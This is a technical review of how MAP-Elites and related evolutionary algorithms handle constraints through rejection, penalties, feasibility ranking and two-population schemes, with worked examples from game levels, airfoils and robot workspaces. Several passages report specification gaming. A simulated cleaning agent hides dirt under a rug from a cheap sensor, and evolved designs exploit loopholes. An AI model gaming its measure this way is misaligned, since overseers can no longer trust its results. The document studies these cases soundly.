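# Constraint handling and feasibility archives in MAP-Elites

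## How MAP-Elites works and where constraints enter

MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites) is an evolutionary search algorithm that returns a collection of solutions, each the best found of its kind. Mouret and Clune (2015) first described it in detail in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, with robot design as the running example. The user chooses some properties in which robots may differ, such as height and weight, and the algorithm looks for the fastest robot for each combination, such as tall and heavy or tall and light. MAP-Elites belongs to a family called quality-diversity algorithms. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, list current uses of these algorithms in robotics, engineering, creative design, scientific discovery and the safety testing of large AI models.

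A solution can score well and still be unacceptable. For example, a video-game level may be easy to survive only because it is almost empty. Constraints are explicit tests that a solution must pass whatever its score, and constraint handling is what an algorithm does with the solutions that fail. Some methods discard them, while others keep them in a separate archive because a failing solution may be only a few changes away from a good one.

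### The loop

The user supplies two functions. The objective, f(x), also called fitness or quality, gives a solution x a single score, such as a robot's speed. The descriptor function, b(x), returns a short list of numbers, called descriptors, that measure properties such as height and weight. The user then divides the range of each descriptor into intervals, which creates a grid of cells called the archive. Three descriptors with eleven intervals each make 1,331 cells.

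The algorithm varies x itself, which may be a blueprint, a script or a list of numbers. In general, nobody can predict which cell a new x will fall into. Mouret and Clune point out that MAP-Elites would be unnecessary if one could move through the cells directly.

A run opens with a batch of random solutions. The algorithm measures each one and puts it in its cell, and where several fall into the same cell the best one stays. After that it repeats four steps:

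1. Pick an occupied cell at random and take its elite, the solution stored there, as a parent.
2. Make a changed copy of the parent by mutation, or combine it with another elite by crossover.
3. Measure the objective and the descriptors of the offspring, often by running a simulation.
4. Find the cell that matches the descriptors. If the cell is empty, the offspring goes in. If it is occupied, the offspring goes in only when its objective is better than the occupant's, and the algorithm then discards the occupant.

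*Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) still describes the loop in these four steps. The run ends when the time or computing budget runs out, or when the archive reaches a target, such as a given coverage (the share of its cells that hold a solution). Mouret and Clune give two reasons why coverage seldom reaches 100 per cent: a robot of a certain height and weight may be physically impossible, or the search may have missed one that is possible. A constraint adds a third reason, because every solution that belongs in a cell may violate it. Coverage can therefore drop after a designer adds a constraint even if the search is no worse.

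Step 1 chooses parents uniformly, without regard to score, so an elite in a poor region of the archive is as likely to reproduce as the best solution in the run. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020) calls the results of this uniform choice surprisingly good, though biased choices can speed up convergence. One benefit is that elites can descend from solutions in distant regions of the archive. Mouret and Clune traced four elites back through an experiment with neural networks and found that their lines of descent often ran through many such regions. This matters for constraint handling because discarding a solution prevents it from having any descendants, whether they would have been good or bad.

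### Competition within a cell

In step 4, a new solution competes with the current occupant of its cell, and this is the only competition in the basic algorithm. Mouret and Clune take the reason from earlier work by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who observed that a single speed contest between butterflies, bacteria, bears and badgers would not find the fastest of each. *Dominated Novelty Search* (Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2025) treats this local competition as the core of the whole family of algorithms. It rewrites MAP-Elites as an ordinary genetic algorithm with one extra step, which sorts the population into cells, keeps the score of the best solution in each cell and sets every other score to minus infinity.

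In an ordinary genetic algorithm, a solution with a very low score, say minus 1,000 after a heavy penalty, would soon be replaced by better ones. In MAP-Elites, it becomes an elite if its cell is empty, and from then on it is as likely as any other elite to be a parent. Keeping it out requires a rule about entry to the cell. *Open-ended search for environments and adapted agents using MAP-Elites* (2023) allows a solution into an empty cell only if its score is above 100.

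Solutions that score well for the wrong reason are also harder to replace in MAP-Elites. A search for a single best solution drops such a solution once a sound one scores higher, but in MAP-Elites the sound one must also fall in the same cell. If the flawed solution has unusual descriptor values, as a nearly empty game level does, it may occupy a cell that no sound solution can reach.

### One requirement written three ways

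Bullet hell games are action games in which the player dodges dense patterns of projectiles. Suppose a designer wants generated levels to have many bullets on the screen. This requirement can take any of three forms.

| Form | Rule | Fate of a nearly empty level |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Prefer the level with more bullets | It loses its cell to any denser level with the same descriptors |
| Descriptor | Sort levels by how much of the screen the bullets occupy | It keeps a cell of its own, alongside the crowded levels |
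| Constraint | Require at least 10 bullets in more than half of the frames | It fails, whatever its score |

A thousand bullets always score higher than five hundred on the objective, but both are equally acceptable under the constraint, and the descriptor does not rank them.

The descriptor and the constraint in the table come from *Talakat* (Khalifa, Lee and colleagues, 2018), which generated bullet hell levels. Its objective was survival, meaning how long an artificial player lasts. One of its descriptors counts the squares of a screen grid that hold at least one bullet, and one of its two constraints is the ten-bullet rule. For levels that fail the constraints, the score is survival multiplied by the share of frames with bullets in them.

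A measure can also switch from a constraint to an objective at a threshold. Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis (2023), in *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity*, generated apartment layouts from a list of rooms with target areas. They scored each room by dividing the smaller of its actual and target areas by the larger, so a room of 15 square metres with a target of 20 scored 0.75, and averaged the scores over all rooms. A layout fails a constraint if its average is below 0.6, and the average is the objective for layouts at or above 0.6. *Towards a Systematic Development Process of Optimization Methods* (2016) lists this kind of switch among the usual final decisions in setting up an optimisation problem.

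Most of the game content generators that Gravina, Khalifa and colleagues surveyed in *Procedural Content Generation through Quality Diversity* (2019) use constraints, usually to ensure that the content is playable. Their likely explanation is that nobody can use a broken game, however good it is otherwise.

### The constrained problem

Fioravanzo and Iacca (2019), in *Evaluating MAP-Elites on Constrained Optimization Problems*, state the general problem as follows:

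minimise f(x) over all x in D,
subject to g_i(x) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m
and h_j(x) = 0 for j = 1, …, p.

Here D is the search space, typically defined by a lower and an upper bound for each variable. The g_i are inequality constraints and the h_j are equality constraints. Mouret and Clune maximise f, while Fioravanzo and Iacca minimise it. Changing the sign of f converts one problem into the other.

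If q(x) is the share of frames with at least ten bullets, the bullet rule fits this form with g(x) = 0.5 − q(x), except when q(x) is exactly 0.5. A level with q(x) = 0.3 has g(x) = 0.2, so it violates the constraint by 0.2. For an equality constraint, the violation is the absolute value of h_j(x). Numerical search rarely reaches exactly zero, so the benchmark that Fioravanzo and Iacca used counts an equality as satisfied when h_j(x) is within 0.0001 of zero.

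MAP-Elites tackles this problem separately for each cell c, searching for the best f(x) subject to the constraints and to b(x) lying in c. Cell membership is formally another constraint, but a solution that falls outside c can be stored in another cell, whereas one that violates any g_i or h_j is excluded from the final result.

How much an algorithm can learn from a failure depends on the constraint. Le Digabel and Wild (2015), in *A Taxonomy of Constraints in Simulation-Based Optimization*, ask four things about each one:

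- whether the test yields an amount of violation or satisfaction, or only pass and fail
- whether the simulation still gives meaningful outputs when the constraint fails, in which case they call the constraint relaxable
- whether one can check it a priori, without running the simulation
- whether the problem formulation states it at all; if not, the constraint is hidden, and typically comes to light when the simulation crashes

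A budget limit is relaxable because simulating a design that exceeds it still gives meaningful results. A ban on negative pumping rates is not relaxable when the groundwater simulator can only model extraction. Methods that use infeasible solutions to guide the search need constraints to be both quantifiable and relaxable, and *Adaptive direct search algorithms with relaxable and quantifiable constraints* (2026) assumes that they are.

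### Infeasible solutions and exploits

A solution is feasible if it satisfies every written constraint and infeasible otherwise. An exploit is a solution that scores well on what the system measures but defeats what the designer wanted. A program can check feasibility, but whether a solution is an exploit depends on the designer's full intent, and the program has only the part that was written down.

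Exploits and infeasible levels overlap, but neither class contains the other. If the objective is survival, a level without bullets gets a perfect score, so it is an exploit, and it is also infeasible because it breaks the ten-bullet rule. A level that always keeps nine well-aimed bullets on the screen is infeasible under the same rule, but it may be fun to play and is not an exploit. A level where ten bullets creep along the top edge of the screen while the player waits at the bottom is a feasible exploit, because it satisfies the rule but gives the player nothing to dodge. It passes through a loophole, a gap between the written constraints and the intent. Here the rule covers bullets on the screen, while the intent was to put bullets in the player's way.

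Real searches have produced feasible exploits. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers, including one about lens design. An evolved lens system met the formal specification and outperformed two published families of solutions by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

Such a loophole differs from a hidden constraint in Le Digabel and Wild's taxonomy, although the two are easy to confuse. The simulation of the thick lens did not crash, and it returned an excellent score. The taxonomy has no class for a requirement that is missing from the formulation while the simulation still gives meaningful outputs. A feasible exploit is hardest to notice when this happens.

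*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection, sorts comparable cases by cause. In some cases the reward itself is flawed, and in others the reward is reasonable but the environment lacks constraints that its designers had left implicit. The paper calls the boundary between the two fuzzy, as one would expect if the same requirement can go into either the objective or a constraint.

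### Where a constraint can act

Constraints can first enter before evaluation, between steps 2 and 3. Le Digabel and Wild recommend checking a constraint here if the check needs no simulation and violating the constraint would make the simulation meaningless, since rejecting a candidate then takes almost no computation. The designer can also repair the candidate at this point. Sfikas and colleagues follow every mutation with a scripted repair that adds missing rooms, reconnects split ones and restores missing doors and windows.

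In step 4, placement, a constraint changes which solution gets the cell. The rule may reject infeasible solutions or lower their scores. *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2026), which uses a variant of MAP-Elites to lay out objects in a workspace, penalises layouts that exceed the workspace bounds. Because those bounds are limits on coordinates, the algorithm's designer could equally choose to check them before evaluation. A stricter rule ranks every feasible solution above every infeasible one and uses the size of the violations to help rank the infeasible ones, as *Preference-Based Constraint Handling for Multi-Objective Design-Decision Optimisation* (2026) does outside MAP-Elites.

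Constraints can also govern which parents are chosen in step 1, if the algorithm keeps some infeasible solutions. Sfikas and colleagues keep a feasible archive and an infeasible one, and draw parents from each in turn. An infeasible parent can have feasible offspring, which go into the feasible archive.

Fioravanzo and Iacca use constraint violations as the descriptors, with one axis of the archive for each constraint. Infeasible solutions then have cells like any others. Feasible ones collect in a corner of the map, and the user can see how much the objective would improve if a constraint were relaxed slightly.

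At all four points, the test covers only what someone has specified. Dharna and colleagues describe the usual response to an exploit as revising the objective, rethinking the task or adding constraints that rule the exploit out. Such repairs have a mixed record. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained a simulated cleaning agent that could carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, where a cheap sensor could not detect it. After Osei penalised both hiding dirt and ending an episode still holding it, the final policy hid nothing and delivered two of the four units, up from none. However, it still ended the episode holding one unit, despite the penalty.

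Lehman and colleagues report a less successful fix. Peter Krcah evolved virtual creatures to jump, but some scored well just by being tall, so he changed the measure to the height gained by the block that started lowest. Some of the next creatures were tall poles that toppled over and swung their feet into the air. This raises the question of whether constraints remove exploits from an archive or redirect the search to exploits that the constraints don't cover.

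## Rejecting or penalising infeasible solutions in a single archive

The simplest ways of handling constraints keep the single archive of MAP-Elites and change only what happens when an infeasible solution arrives at a cell. The algorithm can discard the solution, lower its score, or rank it below every feasible solution. Researchers developed all three methods for genetic algorithms that look for one best solution. Their effects differ in an archive because solutions compete only within their own cell, and some cells receive only one solution.

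### Outright rejection

Researchers in evolutionary computation call discarding every infeasible solution a "death penalty". The method is appealing because it avoids the need to score infeasible solutions and compare those scores with those of feasible ones. Michalewicz, in *Heuristic Methods for Evolutionary Computation Techniques*, writes that it may work reasonably well if the feasible region makes up a fair part of the search space and is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two feasible solutions stays inside the region.

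Rejection works badly when feasible solutions are rare. If the initial batch of random solutions contains none, the archive stays empty, and the algorithm has no parents and can only keep drawing at random. An exact equality constraint makes an empty archive almost certain. Michalewicz adds that a search can often reach the optimum more easily if it can cross an infeasible region. For example, if bridges with two or four supports are feasible but every bridge with three is infeasible, a search that adds one support at a time and rejects infeasible designs never gets from two to four.

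*Constraint-handling in nature-inspired numerical optimization* (Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello, 2011) describes two versions of the death penalty, which either remove an infeasible solution or give it the worst possible score. In MAP-Elites, only removal guarantees that an infeasible solution stays out of the archive, because an empty cell accepts even the worst score. Minimal criteria novelty search, a related method, rewards solutions for being unusual, but only if they pass a basic test.

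### Penalised scores

A penalty lets infeasible solutions compete at a reduced score. Kimbrough, Lu and colleagues (2008), in *On a Feasible–Infeasible Two-Population (FI-2Pop) Genetic Algorithm for Constrained Optimization*, write the reduced score as

W(x) = Z(x) − P(x),

where Z(x) is the objective and P(x) is the total penalty, which is zero for a feasible solution. In the simplest case P(x) = w · v(x), where v(x) is the violation and w is a weight that the designer chooses. Deb (1998), in *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms*, gives a common variant that squares each violation and has a separate weight for each constraint. One weight is enough if the designer first puts all constraints on a similar scale, for instance by dividing a stress by its permitted maximum so that the limit becomes 1.

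In MAP-Elites, a penalised solution competes only with solutions in its own cell. For example, suppose an archive has two cells, A and B. Cell A has two candidates: a feasible solution that scores 6 on the objective, and an infeasible one that scores 9 with a violation of 0.5. Cell B has only one candidate, an infeasible solution that scores 8 with a violation of 1.

With a weight of 2, the infeasible solution in cell A scores 9 − 2 × 0.5 = 8 and beats the feasible one. With a weight of 10, it scores 9 − 10 × 0.5 = 4 and loses. The solution in cell B scores 6 at the lower weight and −2 at the higher one, but it would keep its cell at any finite weight because it is the only solution there.

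| Rule | Elite in cell A | Elite in cell B | Coverage | Total score | Feasible elites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | Feasible, 6 | None | 50% | 6 | 1 |
| Penalty, weight 2 | Infeasible, 8 | Infeasible, 6 | 100% | 14 | 0 |
| Penalty, weight 10 | Feasible, 6 | Infeasible, −2 | 100% | 4 | 1 |

Researchers usually summarise an archive by its coverage and its total score, the sum of all elites' scores. Both figures are misleading here, because the archive with a weight of 2 has full coverage and the highest total but contains no feasible solution. The archive with a weight of 10 holds the same feasible solution as the rejection archive, but its total is lower because cell B contributes −2. The figures are comparable only when they count feasible elites alone, which gives totals of 6 for rejection, 0 for a weight of 2 and 6 for a weight of 10.

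Deleting every infeasible elite after the run is safe only if no feasible solution ever loses its cell to an infeasible one. This filter works with a weight of 10. With a weight of 2, it leaves two cells empty, although the search did find a feasible solution for cell A. The algorithm discarded that solution when it lost to the infeasible one, so the filter cannot recover it, and a user may wrongly conclude that no acceptable design of that kind exists. The algorithm could avoid this loss by saving the best feasible solution of each cell separately, but that amounts to keeping a second archive.

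The penalty weight w needed to keep a feasible solution in its cell depends on the infeasible solution competing with it. An infeasible solution with objective Z₁ and violation v beats a feasible one with objective Z₂ whenever w is less than (Z₁ − Z₂)/v. In cell A this threshold is 3/0.5 = 6, but with a violation of 0.001 it would be 3,000. Solutions that only just break a constraint are therefore the hardest to remove with a penalty proportional to the violation.

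The infeasible elite in cell B also affects the rest of the search, because with uniform selection half of all parents in this small archive come from cell B. That may help, because a mutation could turn the solution into a feasible one, or it may waste evaluations. Kimbrough and colleagues suspect that penalties often perform weakly in ordinary genetic algorithms because they eliminate infeasible solutions too quickly. An archive keeps such solutions, including the nearly empty game level, as long as they are alone in their cells.

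### Choosing the weight

The most common complaint about penalties is that, as Kimbrough and colleagues point out, there is no known way to derive their size from basic principles. Very high penalties amount to rejection in an ordinary genetic algorithm, and very low ones fill the population with infeasible solutions that score well on the objective.

Deb demonstrated both failures on a welded-beam design problem, a minimisation with four variables and five constraints. He ran a genetic algorithm 50 times at each of several penalty weights. With a weight of 1, 13 of the 50 runs found no feasible beam in about 40,000 evaluations, and only three came within 10 per cent of the best-known solution. With large weights, every run found feasible beams, but the best result was in most cases more than 50 per cent away from the optimum. Deb attributed this to the population converging early near the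 first feasible beam, which had a large advantage over infeasible ones.

This kind of takeover should be milder in MAP-Elites, because a feasible solution can displace only the occupant of its own cell. But a single penalty weight has to work in every cell. Michalewicz cites a "minimal penalty rule", which sets the penalty just above the level below which infeasible solutions would be optimal, and warns that the rule is difficult to apply. An archive with several hundred cells may have several hundred such levels, so a weight that is barely sufficient in one cell may be far too low in another.

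Some methods change the penalty weight during the run. Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello review penalties that start small to allow exploration and grow later to preserve the feasible solutions found. Other methods adjust the weight according to how many recent solutions were feasible. These schemes have their own parameters, and a schedule that suits one problem may not suit another. In MAP-Elites, the stored elites must also be rescored when the weight changes. Otherwise, new solutions would be compared with the outdated score of an infeasible elite that entered its cell when the weight was low.

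Kimbrough and colleagues see a more fundamental problem in mixing the objective and the violation in one number. With a weight of 10, a score of 4 may belong to a feasible solution with an objective of 4 or to an infeasible one with an objective of 9. A high objective then makes up for part of the violation, which weakens selection for feasibility. Their FI-2Pop algorithm avoids this by keeping two populations, judging feasible solutions only on the objective and infeasible ones only on their violations. Users of penalties can at least store both numbers for every elite, so they can tell which elites are feasible.

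The objective can be a poor guide until a search reaches the feasible region. Hinterding and Michalewicz, in *Your Brains and My Beauty*, observed this on a minimisation problem with six inequality constraints. As the best solutions came closer to satisfying the constraints, their objective values first rose, and so worsened. The values began to fall only as feasible solutions appeared, after between about 6,000 and 16,000 evaluations. A light penalty would have favoured solutions with low objective values early on, pulling the search away from the feasible region.

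The amount of violation can also be a misleading measure of how good an infeasible solution is. Michalewicz gives the example of a knapsack with a capacity of 99 and two overfull packings of equal value, one weighing 100 and the other 105. The lighter packing has the smaller violation, but it is not clearly better. If it consists of five items weighing 20 each, making it fit requires removing a fifth of the load. The heavier packing may fit after removing a single low-value item of weight 6.

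Penalties are still popular, mostly because they are easy to use. They require no special knowledge of the problem, and in MAP-Elites they change only the score, not the archive, parent selection or placement rule. Deb cites a comparison by Michalewicz and Marc Schoenauer, who concluded that plain fixed penalties were more robust than sophisticated methods, which might work well on some problems but poorly on others.

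A penalty is often sufficient when a small violation is acceptable in practice. The penalty weight then reflects how much extra performance the user would want in return for a given violation. A penalty can also suffice when the user wants only a few of the best designs and can check each by hand. It is a poor choice for a hard requirement if the user intends to rely on every cell of the archive.

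### Ranking feasible solutions first

Deb proposed to do without weights altogether. The method compares solutions in pairs and applies three rules:

1. A feasible solution beats an infeasible one.
2. Of two feasible solutions, the one with the better objective wins.
3. Of two infeasible solutions, the one with the smaller violation wins.

No comparison trades the objective off against the violation, so there is no weight to set between them. The constraints still need a common scale if the algorithm adds up their violations. Deb also writes the rules as a single score for minimisation problems. A feasible solution keeps its objective value f(x), while an infeasible one gets the worst objective value among the feasible solutions in the population plus the sum of its violations. MAP-Elites can apply the three rules directly, because it already compares one new solution with one occupant.

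The rules also don't require the objective value of an infeasible solution. This can avoid a slow simulation if the constraints can be checked without running it. In MAP-Elites, the descriptors must also be computable without the simulation, because the algorithm needs them to find the solution's cell.

Deb tested the method on a problem whose feasible region was a narrow crescent covering about 0.7 per cent of the search space. All 50 runs found feasible solutions, and 58 per cent of the runs came within 1 per cent of the optimum. An earlier method by David Powell and Michael Skolnick also ranked feasible solutions above infeasible ones, but it still used the objective when scoring the latter. With a penalty weight of 1, it found no feasible solution in 11 of 50 runs. In those runs, the population settled on an infeasible point with a good objective value.

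In the two-cell archive, Deb's rules put the feasible solution in cell A and leave the infeasible one in cell B. Coverage is again 100 per cent with only one feasible elite, so the statistics need the same correction as before. Filtering is now safe because an infeasible solution can never replace a feasible one. The rules also push the occupants of cells like B towards feasibility. For example, a second infeasible solution with an objective of 2 and a violation of 0.5 would replace B's occupant, whose violation is 1. With a penalty, it would do so only if the weight were above 12.

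Michalewicz doubts that every feasible solution should outrank every infeasible one, since an infeasible solution may lie right next to the optimum while a feasible one is far from it. Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello report that algorithms with these rules tend to converge too early, because the rules favour feasible solutions so strongly that the population loses diversity. MAP-Elites still keeps diversity across cells, but within a cell the first feasible solution replaces even an excellent one that narrowly violates a constraint.

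Such a ranking favours feasible exploits. The level whose ten bullets creep along the top edge of the screen would replace the level with nine well-aimed bullets in a shared cell, even if the designer preferred the latter.

Two later methods relax the ranking. Stochastic ranking uses a probability set by the user to decide when to compare solutions by objective even if they are infeasible. The ε-constrained method treats a solution as feasible if its violation is no greater than a tolerance ε, which the algorithm may reduce during the run. At ε = 0 it ranks solutions much as Deb's rules do. In an archive, both methods can let an infeasible solution take a cell from a feasible one, so removing infeasible solutions at the end may again leave cells empty.

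### Penalties in an archive of airfoils

In *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination*, Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2017) used penalties in an archive of airfoils, the cross-sections of wings. Their algorithm, Surrogate-Assisted Illumination (SAIL), replaces most of the flow simulations with predictions from a statistical model. According to *BOP-Elites, a Bayesian Optimisation Approach to Quality Diversity Search* (2023), SAIL was the first algorithm to speed up MAP-Elites in this way.

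The task was to minimise the drag of airfoils with the same area as the RAE2822, an existing high-performing airfoil, and at least as much lift. Ten numbers define each shape. The descriptors are the height of the highest point on the upper surface and its position along the airfoil's length. Each is divided into 25 intervals, which makes 625 cells. The encoding cannot produce shapes with a high peak close to the leading edge, so the comparisons cover the remaining 577 cells.

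The score is a product of three terms:

score = drag score × lift penalty × area penalty

- The drag score is −log(C_D), where C_D is the drag coefficient, so lower drag gives a higher score.
- The lift penalty is 1 if the airfoil has at least as much lift as the RAE2822. Otherwise it is the square of the ratio between the two lifts.
- The area penalty is (1 − d)⁷, where d is the relative difference in area. An airfoil that is 10 per cent too large has d = 0.1.

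An airfoil with 10 per cent too little lift keeps 0.9² = 81 per cent of its drag score, while one whose area is off by 10 per cent keeps 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent. Small deviations lower the score only slightly, so an airfoil with a drag score of 5 and 1 per cent too little lift still has a final score of 4.90. It would therefore replace an airfoil in the same cell that meets both requirements and has a drag score of 4.8. The drag score must also be positive, as it is here, because multiplying a negative score by a factor below 1 would improve it.

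SAIL first simulates 50 airfoils spread evenly over the search space and trains Gaussian process models on the results. A Gaussian process predicts a value for an untested design and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. MAP-Elites then fills an archive using only these models. At this stage the drag term is μ + κσ, where μ is the predicted drag score, σ is its uncertainty and κ sets how much the search favours uncertain designs. SAIL takes ten airfoils from cells spread across this archive, simulates them and retrains the models. It repeats this cycle until it has run 1,000 simulations. A final run of MAP-Elites, without the bonus for uncertainty, produces the map of predicted best designs.

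The area can be calculated directly from the shape, so its penalty stays the same throughout. Lift requires a simulation, so while SAIL searches on the model, it predicts lift and replaces the lift penalty with the probability that an airfoil has enough. Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2018) describe this as classification in *Data-Efficient Design Exploration through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination*, because an airfoil gains nothing from having more lift than necessary.

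The substitution changes what the penalty measures. An airfoil with 99 per cent of the required lift keeps 98 per cent of its drag score when the simulator evaluates it. When the model predicts the same lift, the airfoil keeps nearly half its score if the prediction is very uncertain and almost none if the uncertainty is very small. As the uncertainty shrinks, the penalty approaches a pass-or-fail test. Even then, an airfoil with a score near zero can occupy a cell that has no other candidate.

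Gaier and colleagues ran each method 20 times. They estimated the best possible score in each cell with CMA-ES, a standard optimiser that looks for a single best solution, using 1,000 simulations per cell in every run. This took about 11.5 million simulations in total. With only 1,000 simulations for the whole archive, SAIL produced designs within 5 per cent of those best scores in nearly half the cells. Ordinary MAP-Elites could not match SAIL even with 100,000 simulations. When the team simulated the final designs, more than 90 per cent of the drag predictions and more than 80 per cent of the lift predictions were within 5 per cent of the true values.

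These results concern penalised scores and prediction errors, and the study does not report how many airfoils fully meet the lift and area requirements. A lift shortfall of 5 per cent breaks the constraint but lowers the score by only about 10 per cent. Anyone who needs the full lift would have to simulate the final designs and filter them, and might then find gaps where a non-compliant airfoil had displaced a compliant one. The penalties are probably adequate for Gaier and colleagues' purpose, which is to help designers explore the options at the start of a project, when a shape with slightly too little lift can still be a useful starting point.

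SAIL can also reject a few designs by skipping any that prove invalid when chosen for simulation and drawing the next one. The largest drag errors clustered in a region where the flow simulator often failed to reach a valid result, so the map is least reliable there. The lift and area penalties do not account for this hidden constraint.

### Spacing rules in an archive of robot workspaces

The layouts in *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees* must meet stricter requirements. A person uses a joystick to steer a robot arm towards one of several objects on a table, and the robot has to infer which object the person wants. The search looks for arrangements of the objects that make this inference reliable. Its descriptors are the average distance between objects and the distance from the centre of the arrangement to the centre of the workspace. Each descriptor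 is divided into 20 intervals, so the archive has 400 cells.

Every object must lie within an area of 55 by 90 centimetres, at least 12 centimetres from any other object and at least 15 centimetres from the starting position of the robot's hand. The main text presents these as requirements on all candidate layouts, which ensure that the archived ones are physically realisable. In the appendix, however, they are implemented as additive penalties in the objective, which only discourage infeasible layouts from entering the archive. As cell B showed, a penalty alone does not keep an infeasible layout out of an empty cell, and the study mentions no further rule or final filter that would.

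This affects how to read the coverage, which ranged from 93.5 to 100 per cent across six table scenes with two to eight candidate objects. The coverage figures do not establish the study's assumption that the archives give practitioners hundreds of feasible layouts to choose from, though the assumption may be correct. Cells for tightly packed layouts are the most likely to hold violations, since a small average distance is hard to combine with a gap of 12 centimetres, especially for eight objects.

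The main experiment is less exposed to this problem, because it used only the best layout from each archive. In five of the six scenes, the robot identified the intended object every time with that layout. Checking a single layout is easy, because even eight objects have only 28 distances between them. The study already samples its random comparison layouts within the spacing limits, and the search could reject candidates that break those limits. Coverage would then count only permissible layouts, and an empty cell would mean that the search had found none for that combination.

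## Evolving feasible and infeasible solutions in separate populations

Under Deb's rules, a feasible solution always beats an infeasible one. Kimbrough and colleagues' Feasible–Infeasible Two-Population genetic algorithm (FI-2Pop) keeps the two kinds of solution in separate populations, so they don't compete with each other.

FI-2Pop looks for a single best solution and has no archive. *Intentional Computational Level Design* (2019) explains that Constrained MAP-Elites adapts FI-2Pop to an archive by keeping a feasible and an infeasible population in every cell.

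### One generation of FI-2Pop

Each population holds up to 50 solutions. A run goes as follows:

1. Draw random solutions until 50 feasible ones turn up or 5,000 draws have passed, then do the same for infeasible ones. The run goes ahead even if one population is short or empty.
2. Choose parents from the feasible population, giving those with better objective values a higher chance, and produce 50 offspring by crossover and mutation.
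3. Test every offspring. The feasible ones go into the next feasible population. The infeasible ones join the infeasible population, which then shrinks to 50 by a selection that favours small total violations.
4. Choose parents from the infeasible population, giving those with smaller total violations a higher chance, and produce another 50 offspring.
5. Test these as well. The infeasible ones stay in the infeasible population. The feasible ones join the next feasible population, which shrinks to 50 on the basis of objective values. Return to step 2.

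Parents from different populations never mate. Genetic material passes between the populations only when an offspring differs in feasibility from its parents. For example, two bridges that are slightly too weak may produce one that is strong enough. The new bridge moves to the feasible population, where, unlike in the infeasible population, cost affects selection.

FI-2Pop can start without any feasible solution. Kimbrough and colleagues mention a financial model for which it ran for more than 2,500 generations before finding one. GENOCOP III, an older genetic algorithm, also keeps two populations, but it uses a repair procedure to make infeasible solutions feasible, whereas FI-2Pop relies on selection.

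### Searching near the boundary

The best solution to a constrained problem often lies on or near the boundary of the feasible region, because the constraint stops the objective from improving further. For example, the cheapest bridge that can carry a given load is usually one that can only just carry it. Selection for small constraint violations moves the infeasible population towards this boundary. Offspring resemble their parents, so any feasible offspring of this population tend to land just inside the boundary.

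These offspring also add variety. Selection for low cost has made the bridges already in the feasible population similar to one another, but the offspring are likely to differ from them because their parents survived regardless of cost.

However, the boundary may be long, and most of it may be far from the optimum. Selection on violations does not favour a cheap bridge over an expensive one that is equally close to being strong enough. Migration from the feasible population draws the infeasible population towards the useful part of the boundary. Some offspring of good feasible bridges are slightly too weak, and these enter the infeasible population near where the feasible search is already concentrated.

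Kimbrough and colleagues also describe cases where the method should do badly. If the optimum lies well inside the feasible region, the infeasible population may contribute nothing and slow the search. The search can also go wrong if some solutions near the boundary are almost as good as an optimum in the interior. Suppose a game level is most fun at medium difficulty, and the only constraint is a maximum difficulty. The infeasible population will keep supplying levels that are almost too hard, and if some of these are nearly as much fun as the best level, the search may settle on them. Kimbrough and colleagues suggest that rejecting infeasible solutions outright might work better in such a case.

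### Evidence from a single run

Kimbrough and colleagues followed one run in detail to see whether the populations behave as predicted. The test problem was a published minimisation task with three continuous variables, four yes-or-no variables and nine inequality constraints. The run came within about 0.5 per cent of the published minimum of 4.5796 by generation 136, and after 5,000 generations it matched that minimum to four decimal places.

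They tracked the centroid of each population, which is the average of all its solutions, and measured the squared distance between the two centroids as

d = (μ_F − μ_I)ᵀ C⁻¹ (μ_F − μ_I).

Here μ_F and μ_I are the centroids of the feasible and infeasible populations, and C is the covariance matrix of solutions sampled from both during the run. Multiplying by its inverse puts the variables on a common scale and prevents correlated variables from counting twice. The feasible centroid moved little after roughly 30 generations. The infeasible centroid kept moving, and the two were close together by the end.

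| Average over 100 generations | First 100 | Last 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Total violation of an infeasible solution | 0.282 | 0.013 |
| Feasible offspring of infeasible parents, per generation | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Infeasible offspring of feasible parents, per generation | 7.3 | 4.8 |
| Median objective value in the infeasible population (lower is better) | 7.12 | 5.25 |

The infeasible population ended up just outside the boundary and supplied about three feasible solutions per generation throughout. Its objective values also improved, although the algorithm never selected infeasible solutions by objective value. Kimbrough and colleagues attribute this improvement to migrants from the feasible population. The centroids therefore moved closer together partly because of migration, which does not show that the infeasible population found the right part of the boundary independently.

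The history of the four yes-or-no variables is better evidence that infeasible solutions are worth keeping. Their optimal combination first appeared in the feasible population in generation 20 and then vanished. It reappeared in the infeasible population in generation 26 and was present there in most of the remaining generations.

One infeasible solution had an objective value of 4.470, about 2.4 per cent better than the feasible optimum. It broke only one constraint, exceeding the limit by 5 per cent. A user who can negotiate that limit can see from this solution how much relaxing it would improve the objective.

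Kimbrough and colleagues describe the run as typical, and Kimbrough, Lu and Wood (2004), in *Exploring the Evolutionary Details of a Feasible-Infeasible Two-Population GA*, had reported the same steady exchange of offspring on several test problems. But the problem suits the method because its published optimum lies on the boundary, with five of the nine constraints at their limits. The run therefore illustrates the boundary argument but cannot test the warning about interior optima.

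Kimbrough and colleagues also address a theoretical objection. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, all black-box search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible objective function. Kimbrough and colleagues prove that this equality need not hold when the constraints are fixed and at least one solution is feasible and at least one is infeasible. One algorithm can then be better on average than another, but experiments are still needed to show whether FI-2Pop outperforms other algorithms, or even random search.

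### Game levels and the choice of feasibility score

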